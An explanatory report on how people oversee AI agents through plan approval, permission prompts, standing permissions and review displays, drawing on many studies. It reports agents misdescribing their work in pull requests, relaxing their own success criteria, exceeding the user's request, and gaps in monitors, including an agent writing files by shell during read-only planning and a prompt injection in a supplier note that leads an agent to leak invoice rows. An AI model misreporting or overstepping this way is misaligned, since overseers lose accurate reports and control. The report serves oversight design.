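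A plan can go through many revisions. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and analysed 102 Reddit threads. Some developers had the agent interview them about missing details before it wrote the plan, and others had a second model criticise the draft. Much of the benefit may therefore come before approval, when the agent's questions make developers decide what they want. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treats this joint planning as a form of oversight, separate from watching an agent work and from reviewing the result.

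Not every task needs a plan. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to that feature of its coding agent Build, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames, formatting or obvious bug fixes. The one-line billing fix needs no plan because the diff is shorter than a description of it would be.

### Three coding agents

In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads files, runs commands to explore the code, and writes a plan. According to Anthropic, the user then has three main choices. They can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second model reviews its actions instead of the user. They can approve the plan but review each edit. Or they can keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it themselves. (The next section compares how often users reject plans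 and single actions.)

The two kinds of approval apply to the same plan but cover very different amounts of work. A user who reviews each edit has a second chance to notice a mistake, while one who chooses auto mode may see nothing more until the work is finished. If the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, the first option turns off all further prompts. In terminal sessions where that bypass is available, Claude Code doesn't block edits during planning either. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because the keys that normally switch modes approve the plan when the approval prompt is open.

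Build works in much the same way, but its users can comment on particular lines of the plan, as they would when reviewing code. It always shows the plan for review, even to users who have told it to approve everything automatically. That setting applies again once plan mode ends. xAI says that Build blocks the agent's editing tools during planning, but that the agent can still write to a file through a shell command, and any helper agents it starts can edit files.

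OpenDev, an open-source agent that runs in the terminal, once had a planning mode like these. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, explains that the agent sometimes failed to leave it, so the session stayed read-only until the user stepped in. In the current version, the main agent starts a separate planning agent that has only read-only tools. The main agent then shows the finished plan to the user, who approves it or asks for a revision. Because the main agent never changes mode, it can't get stuck in one. It also keeps its writing tools throughout, so the read-only guarantee covers only the planner. (A later section explains how software can enforce the wait.)

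### Planning an experiment on a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. An interruption to its beam usually means losing at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares and runs measurements there. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the underlying software, which writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. Each step lists its inputs and the earlier steps that supply them, and an operator can approve, edit or reject steps individually.

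In one example, a user asked the agent to look up the smallest and largest gaps over the past three days for a set of magnets with adjustable gaps, then move each magnet through that range and back while measuring the beam size. The plan was to work out the dates, find the right control channels, fetch the records, calculate the range, run the scan and plot the results. The agent took a few minutes to prepare a measurement that would normally need several hours of programming. This was a single demonstration, and the paper reports no failure rate.

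The software can show the whole plan for approval, but the accelerator's compulsory safeguard is that an operator must approve anything that can change the machine's settings. The plan alone would be a weak basis for that decision, because the agent writes it before anyone has calculated the range or written the program that will move the magnets. By the time the agent asks to run the scan, the operator can inspect the actual numbers and code.

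### What a reviewable plan contains

Developers rarely publish their agents' plans. In May 2026, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub for plans in the folders where coding tools usually store them, and found 85 plans in 10 projects (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). One Salesforce project contained 66 of them, and one person contributed 64 of those, so the collection largely reflects one developer's habits.

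The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest was 5,227. Of the 85 plans, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on the files or places to change, and 40 on testing. Abubakar and colleagues suggest these three as the minimum, because together they cover what the agent will do, where, and how to tell whether it worked. Judging by their sections, at least 45 plans didn't meet that minimum. The study didn't test whether fuller plans lead to better code.

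OpenDev's plans have seven parts, including the goal, the context, any new files and the risks. Developers in the study by Park and colleagues also wrote down what the agent must not do. Some listed the only files it could change, and one recommended a definition of done, such as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Limits like these give the reviewer something definite to check afterwards.

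A plan for the 4,000 invoices might look like this:

> **Goal:** Credit customers we overcharged for users added mid-month from January to June.
> **Assumption:** Clause 7 of the contract charges added users by the day.
> **Steps:** Recalculate the invoices on a copy of the database, list the differences, issue credit notes, email the customers.
> **Will not change:** Original invoices, disputed invoices, closed accounts.
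> **Limits:** About 4,000 credits, $80,000 in total.
> **Check:** Compare 20 credits with amounts worked out by hand.
> **Cannot be undone:** Sending the emails.

The account manager can see that clause 7 is the first thing to check without understanding the billing program. If the agent had left out the assumption, the steps would have looked just as sensible.

### An experiment with 248 people

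*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a sensible-looking plan. In the study, 248 people used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent's plan was flawed in the three tasks that people saw as riskier and correct in the other three, so the design can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

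The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One left both planning and execution to the agent. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. A third couldn't edit the plan but checked each action and could accept, comment on or replace it. The fourth could edit the plan and also checked each action. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded how often the task ended correctly.

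| Task | Plan score: agent's draft | Plan score: users could edit | Correct: no involvement | Correct: checked actions | Correct: edited plan | Correct: did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
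| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange. The agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Nobody got a correct result from the original plan. In the groups that could edit the plan, some people split the step in two, and 10% to 13% of participants succeeded.

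On the alarm task, the agent's plan was already correct, and people who could edit it sometimes made it worse. Success fell from 95% with no user involvement to 75% among people who only edited the plan. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans, and the differences in average success between the groups could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as well judged if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. For the three tasks with correct plans, 75% to 97% of answers were well judged, depending on the task and group, compared with 3% to 27% for the tasks with flawed plans. Each group averaged 50% or 51% regardless of involvement, about what it would have scored by trusting every plan.

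This measure is somewhat harsh. The credit card plan was imperfect, but the agent still completed the payment correctly 78% of the time without help, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency exchange is a better test because its plan never worked. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit that plan trusted it. The flaw was hard to see because the plan mentioned both transactions and was wrong only in how the agent would carry it out.

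He et al. think the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". People with more experience of automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done the task correctly.

Editing plans also raised people's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions raised their ratings of effort. Both groups were less confident about the stage they took part in.

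Newer models write much better plans, and the participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A business owner spending real money might read more carefully. But if nearly every plan is correct, people are more likely to get used to approving plans without checking them closely. The researchers suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. In the currency exchange, that would have shown one transaction where the user had asked for two. They also suggest letting the agent simulate the whole plan first, so that people can judge the result as well as the plan.

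### What a plan cannot show

The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked its actions could correct the choice, and 22% to 23% of them succeeded, compared with 3% to 6% of the others. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this mistake, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

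Such failures were common in the experiment, where 235 of the 717 cases with a perfect plan ended with a wrong result. In about half of those, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. For example, the billing plan's step "issue credit notes" is the same whether the agent later enters $20 or $2,000.

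After approval, an agent may also discover something its plan doesn't cover. Halfway through the invoices, the billing agent may find that support staff have already refunded some customers by hand, and it then has to stop or guess. One developer interviewed by Park and colleagues said that agents fill such gaps by guessing, and that he sees the guesses only when he reviews the finished work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test for monitoring programs that look for these hidden choices, including assumptions an agent made because its instructions were incomplete.

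Side effects are harder still, because the agent and the reviewer may both be unaware of them. The company's accounting software might email customers automatically when it issues a credit note. Each customer would then get two messages, even though every step of the plan was correct. A trial on a copy of the system could reveal the duplication.

### When the agent should return for approval

An agent may not follow a plan even after it's approved. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four models, tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. The models often skipped steps or changed the order. When the researchers changed the plan to put the test after the fix, one model still mostly wrote the test first.

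All four models fixed more bugs with the plan than without it, and more still when the software repeated the plan to them every five steps. But a plan with an important step missing could be worse than no plan. Each model also consistently fixed between 4 and 16 of the 497 bugs only when it had no plan. Typically, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing the code to pass it. The study shows that departing from a plan is sometimes right, but it doesn't show how often agents break an agreement with a user, because the plans were general instructions that no user had approved.

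An agent that stopped at every small departure would turn one approval into dozens. A workable rule is to return when the change affects something the reviewer relied on when approving the plan. For the invoices, that might mean:

| Continue and record the change | Stop and ask again |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the invoices in a different order | The contract charged full months until March |
| Read another file or run an extra test | Some wrong invoices date from before January |
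| Retry a credit note that failed to save | The total is heading for $210,000 |
| Use a faster way to compare the amounts | Cancelling invoices now looks simpler than issuing credits |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan first, then asking for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. In OpenDev, the agent can call the planner again if a failed test reveals a deeper problem, two software packages conflict, or the scope changes. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues objected to any work outside the plan, even if it looked reasonable. The agent also shouldn't relax its own success criteria without asking, as some developers had seen agents do.

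The agent may not notice that it has departed from the plan, so something else should check. An ordinary program can compare the number of credits and their total with the plan's limits. For steps that are harder to count, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an AI judge that compares the record of a run with the original plan and any revised version. The judge counts a skipped step as a failure even if the final result is good. A company could run a check like this before each irreversible step instead of waiting until the end.

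General safety checks may not catch an agent that departs from its approved plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, among other things. But if the request is to fix wrong invoices and the approved plan is to credit them, an agent that cancels them instead may still be within the request. The accelerator's software can write a new plan by itself after an error, but an operator must approve any program that changes the machine's settings, whichever plan it came from.

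When the agent returns, it should show what has changed since the plan was approved and what it has already done. If 2,300 customers have received their credits and emails, it is too late to start over. The account manager has to decide what to do about the other 1,700 and whether the first 2,300 need a second email.

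## Choosing how much each approval covers

Approving the billing agent's plan can allow thousands of credit notes, while approving a permission prompt allows one command. An approval can also cover something between these two, or more than one plan. With small units, the reviewer makes many decisions about specific actions. Larger units reduce the number of decisions, but each one then covers work that nobody has checked in detail.

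### From one action to a standing rule

| Approval unit | What the reviewer sees | Decisions | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command | One per action | Harm that depends on earlier actions |
| Each edit | A few changed lines | One per edit | Effects on text or code elsewhere |
| Each file | All changes to one file | One per file | Changes that clash with another file |
| Each task | A plan, a finished diff, or both | One or two | With a plan, mistakes in carrying it out; with a diff, anything done outside the files |
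| A daily batch | The results of many tasks | One per result, in one sitting | A mistake repeated across the whole batch |
| A standing permission | A rule, with no particular action in view | One, in advance | Every later action that fits the rule |

Approving even a single action can allow many changes, because a command like "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

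Products usually combine approvals of different scope. According to Snowflake's guide *Permission modes*, users of its agent CoCo can allow a command once, for the rest of the chat, or always. CoCo makes most file edits without asking, but asks before changing certain files, such as the list of outside software a project uses. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of its pull request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer with little transparency or user control.

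A daily batch suits agents that work overnight. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has research agents that return finished pull requests for review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer can compare the results, but if the agent misread something in the evening, every pull request may contain the same mistake.

Approval prompts don't suit overnight work, because an agent that has to ask will wait until morning. Snowflake suggests running a new automation once by hand and approving the tools it needs. Those few approvals then become standing permissions, so later runs don't stop to ask.

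### A session of 120 actions

Suppose the billing agent needs 120 actions to fix the program and correct the wrong invoices. Most read files, run tests or edit a copy of the code. Three have effects elsewhere: merging the fix, issuing the credit notes and emailing the customers. The company could gate those three, requiring the agent to get approval just before each one.

| Arrangement | Decisions | Reviewer's time | Actions not seen before they run |
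|---|---|---|---|
| 120 prompts at 8 seconds each | 120 | 16 minutes | 0 |
| One plan (4 minutes) and three gated actions (1 minute each) | 4 | 7 minutes | 117 |
| The same, plus a 10-minute review of the final diff | 5 | 17 minutes | 117 |

The last arrangement takes only a minute longer than answering every prompt. The reviewer no longer sees each action beforehand, but gets ten uninterrupted minutes to read the edits together before the merge.

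A quick look at a proposed action can realistically take about eight seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who decided on every action spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per action, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

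More careful decisions take longer. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 to 39 seconds when the screen also showed the earlier steps. At those speeds, 120 prompts would take 33 to 77 minutes.

The arrangements that take less review time depend on requiring approval for the right three actions. If the agent also sent customer records to an outside website, the final diff wouldn't show it. The other 117 actions therefore have to run where they can't reach customers, live data or the internet.

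Finding a mistake late also wastes time. In *When Should Users Check?*, eight people looked at the agent's finished result, and if it was wrong, they usually read the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The paper's model compares the time a check takes with the time that checking earlier would save on finding mistakes and redoing steps. In one five-step example, a user who has confirmed step 1 should check again after steps 2 and 3, but can check steps 4 and 5 together.

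The researchers then tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that made planted errors while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. A more accurate agent would need fewer checks. One useful check on the billing agent would come after it calculates the first 20 credits and before it calculates the other 3,980.

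### What approving single actions misses

Hossain and colleagues give an example in which every action looks fine. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Sending it is wrong only because the agent earlier copied the raw rows into it.

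In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four kinds of approval screen, with 20 people per kind. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who saw a summary of the user's original restriction, the file's history and the combined effect of sending it approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. People who saw the same facts as a plain list in time order approved 32.5%, and the difference between the list and the summary could be chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so these reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than most.

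Actions that each stay within their limit can also add up to more than the user intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents working on a task that allows one purchase. If each has its own limit of one item, together they can buy two. A shared count prevents this. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of asking for approval again for each command when several commands carry out one decision the user has already approved.

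### Do plans get more scrutiny than prompts?

People seem to treat plans and single actions very differently. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear from the article whether those two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

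Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most prompts by default. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, and contrasts it with their pushback on plans. Both parts of that inference need testing.

A user who rejects a plan may only want changes, since the only alternative to approving a plan in Claude Code is to keep planning. If every user kept revising until they approved, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 64 rejected plans for every 100 approved ones, or an average of less than one round of changes per task. Some rejections may have prevented a serious mistake, while in other cases the user may only have wanted an extra test. People may also choose plan mode for the tasks they care about most.

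The 97% is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful. A careful reviewer who stops 90 of them and also refuses 2% of the harmless ones will refuse 288 commands. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 3% at random will refuse 300, but only about 3 of those will be harmful. Both reviewers approve about 97% of the commands.

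*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Self-reports probably understate inattention, so planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in a separate experiment, is a better way to test prompts.

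The plan figures have no such test behind them. They show that people have more to say about a plan than about a command, which is a good reason to use plans because people can correct the agent early. But they don't show that people catch more bad plans. In He and colleagues' currency exchange task, most people trusted a plan that never worked.

### Microsoft's experience with Windows Vista

Microsoft had a similar problem with User Account Control, which made Windows Vista ask users for approval before a program could change the system. The prompts were so unpopular that Apple mocked them in a television advertisement, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008).

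*User Account Control* (Fathi, October 2008), written by a Microsoft vice president, reports that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. People didn't refuse a larger share of prompts as prompts became rarer, though perhaps few of the remaining ones deserved refusal. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a prompt, which is more direct evidence that people weren't paying attention. With redesigned prompts that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% could.

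The prompts had more effect on software makers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered them fell from 775,312 to 168,149 as companies rewrote software that had requested more rights than it needed. Agent developers can do the same by giving the agent a narrow tool for a common job, so that it doesn't need a general command.

For Windows 7, Microsoft compared test users who saw every prompt with users who saw prompts only when a program, not the user, tried to change the system. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about one session in 7 for the first group and one in 24 for the second. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malware got onto the computer. Microsoft made the reduced set the default. The threshold of two prompts per session comes from ordinary computer use in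 2009, but 120 is far above it.

Commenters on DeVaan's post objected that, under the new default, a program could switch the prompts off without triggering one. DeVaan had argued that such a program would already have to be running on the computer, but an agent always is, so it should never be able to change its own permissions without approval.

### Standing permissions that cover too much

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) shows how a standing permission can be used beyond its original purpose. An agent answering a product inquiry asks to search a sales folder for prices, and the user clicks "Always allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home folder, and no prompt appears because the permission applies to the tool, not to a particular folder.

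Their software instead offers permissions of different sizes, such as one file or one folder, and asks again when the agent goes outside them. In a study, 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as "Always allow" for a whole tool. In 50 real sessions, the software detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary.

A permission can also be too narrow. CoCo ties approval of a database command to its exact wording, so changing one date can bring up a new prompt. Claude Code takes a middle course. According to Anthropic, it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

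People don't necessarily set useful rules when they have the chance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. The rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. Most of the overreach got through because people approved it when the agent asked, not because an "allow" rule permitted it.

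Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. Broad categories are part of the problem with the rules, since "spend money" covers both an airport ride that the user requested and a lounge pass that nobody mentioned. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for reading private information, even though every such action in the experiment was overreach. The scripted day had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the participants with rules separately, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

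### Approving only part of a proposal

Partial approval lets the reviewer accept the good parts of a proposal, but the parts may depend on each other. If the agent renames a function in six files and the reviewer approves five, the sixth will call a function that no longer exists. The software should link such changes, or test the approved part by itself before applying it.

Refusing a part can also have less effect than the reviewer expects. When a CoCo user rejects a command, the agent may try something else. A programmer who refuses a command to delete old invoices may mean that the invoices must stay, but the agent may move them to another folder or overwrite them instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. In Claude Code, users can attach a note to most decisions to explain which they mean.

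The opposite error is to treat an approval as covering more than the user agreed to. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

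### Grouping actions by risk

Another approach is to vary how much each approval covers according to the level of risk. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. The agents read logs and documentation without asking and can change files in the user's own project, but they must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

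Grouping actions by risk makes it easy for reviewers to approve the "low risk" group without opening it, so a wrong label matters more than it would in a list of separate actions. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by consequence and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. These rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Of ten tools that Yan chose for being hard to classify, five received different action labels across repeated runs.

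The division between reading and writing is also a poor guide to risk, because an agent that only reads can still open payroll records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of people were more willing to grant read-only permissions, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

Grouping can also hide the kind of harm in the auditor's case. The agent read the invoices, wrote a file and sent it to an approved recipient, and a scheme that sorts actions one by one might pass all three. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

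## Showing the reviewer what will happen

The reviewer decides from what the screen shows, whether the approval covers one command or a whole night's work. The screen therefore has to show accurately what will run, including any effects the agent didn't mention.

### One deletion shown three ways

Suppose someone asks the billing agent to speed up the customer search page. The agent finds many customers who haven't logged in for a long time and proposes to "tidy old records". Its command would delete 4,312 rows from the live customer table. The software could present this proposal to the account manager in three ways.

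| Display | What the account manager sees |
|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | "Tidy old records to speed up customer search." |
| A display that ordinary software builds from the command | Delete from table "customers" in the live database where the last login was before 1 January 2025. Rows that match now: 4,312. |
| A preview of the result, from a run on a copy | Customers: 11,870 before, 7,558 after. Invoices: 9,106 also deleted. Deleted customers with a paid subscription: 212. |

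The summary is technically true, but "tidy" could equally mean archiving the records or fixing their formatting. The same model wrote the command and the summary, so if it misunderstands the command, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

For the second display, a program reads the table, condition and database address from the pending command and counts the matching rows in the database, so the result doesn't depend on the model's understanding. This works well for actions with a few definite parameters, such as a payment's recipient and amount, and badly for a script that could do almost anything. The count also misses the invoices, which this database automatically deletes along with the customer under a rule the command doesn't mention.

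The preview reveals the invoices because the copy follows the same rule. It reveals the paying customers only because somebody told the software to check for them. As with any trial copy, the result is only as good as the match with the live system. (The next section covers how to tie an approval to the exact command, so that it lapses if the command changes.)

In network engineering, too, a valid command can have unintended effects. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) note in *Aether* that common automation tools check a configuration's syntax and structure, but not whether the change would break a critical policy. They propose testing changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

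The agent's summary is still useful for explaining why it wants to delete the records, which no program can work out from the command. It should appear below the facts the software has collected, labeled as the agent's account. The order matters because people read selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 25.2% of respondents said they focus on the command or title of a permission request, and 31.8% said they check the file it names.

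### When descriptions and code disagree

Pull requests let researchers measure how often agents misdescribe their work, because the description and the code are both public. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset. A program checked whether each description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the type of task. It flagged 406 (1.7%) as clearly mismatched.

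The true share is probably higher. Two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the program had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches and that about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The program also can't detect subtle errors, so a vague description of a one-line deletion might well pass all three checks.

The researchers then sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished. A false claim may leave a bug in place while everyone believes the agent has fixed it. An understated scope is more dangerous at the approval step, because the reviewer approves more than they know about.

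Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones that they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from one agent:

| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Accepted, mismatched | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
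| Cursor | 31 of 682 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 52. After adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, the researchers still found that mismatched pull requests were accepted less often and merged more slowly. But the delay was clear only for Codex, whose mismatched pull requests took a mean of 38.6 hours to merge, compared with 5.7 hours for the rest. For three of the other agents, the few mismatched pull requests that people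 merged were merged faster than the rest.

For the four agents other than Copilot, maintainers merged 107 of 172 pull requests whose descriptions did not match the code. The code may have been fine, and the maintainers may have read it instead of the description. But any who relied on the description approved something other than what they thought.

Better writing doesn't reliably change the outcome either. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that higher-quality commit messages, the notes attached to individual saved changes, didn't consistently raise acceptance or shorten review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that people still merged some pull requests with poorly structured descriptions. It does seem to help to state what feedback the author wants. Reviewers engage more with pull requests whose descriptions do this, according to a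 study by Pirouzkhah and colleagues that Duma and colleagues cite. For the deletion, the request might be "Please confirm that customers who never log in aren't still paying us."

### What evidence reviewers ask for

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers, asking them the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

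| Share of reviewers | People's pull requests | AI's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Want a clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Want to know which parts AI wrote and which a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
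| Want someone to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The last three rows show what reviewers most wanted to receive before starting. Reviewers run or inspect tests more often for AI-written code (65.0% against 52.1%), though fewer accept tests as sufficient. Some said an agent's tests can be superficial or repeat the mistake in its code. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

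Reviewers asked for screenshots from before and after a change, example rows, results from a staging copy, and confirmation that somebody had run the examples an agent wrote. Example rows would help only partly with the deletion. If the account manager saw 20 of the 4,312 customers, picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one paying customer would be 64%. With 60 rows it would be 95%. A program that checks the subscription field of every row would find all 212 paying customers, so example rows are most useful for problems nobody has thought to check for.

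Salerno and colleagues found similar doubts in a study that also appeared that October. Of the 115 people surveyed, 62.6% doubted the actions agents said they were taking. One of the 18 people interviewed had approved an action and then seen the agent do something they didn't expect. Another steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something without showing the changes. Among survey respondents, 73.9% review the changes themselves, and 67.0% check the agent's reasoning or logs. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the changes because it is partly the agent's own account.

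People who review code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked how often they approved seven types of action, such as installing software or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be chance. Careful code review can't make up for carelessly approving an action such as reading a secret file, which leaves no trace in the code.

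Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though cautious people may both inspect diffs and look closely at risky actions. If the suggestion is right, reviewers should see an action as a list of specific effects, as they see a code change in a diff.

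These surveys record what people say they want. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is better evidence that it helps, because people approved far fewer harmful requests when the screen also showed where a file's contents came from.

### What the agent left out

A diff shows what will change, but it can't show what the agent should have changed and didn't. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported problems in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed official tests that the agent couldn't see, 76 of them because something was missing. In one, the task was to make a program reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check and a test, and both looked right. But Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the check still let 1 through.

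The researchers then tested whether AI models could catch such failures. The smallest model, shown only the code change, accepted all nine omissions in the first set of 32 attempts. GPT-4.1, shown an organised list of possible gaps that nobody had checked, caught 91% of the faulty attempts in that set but also rejected 86% of the good ones. Given the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly.

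Most real tasks have no official tests. When the researchers replaced official tests with automatically generated tests and code checks, the system caught 76% of faulty attempts but also wrongly rejected 66% of good ones. People may review differently from these models, but a warning that something might be missing is of little use to anyone who can't check.

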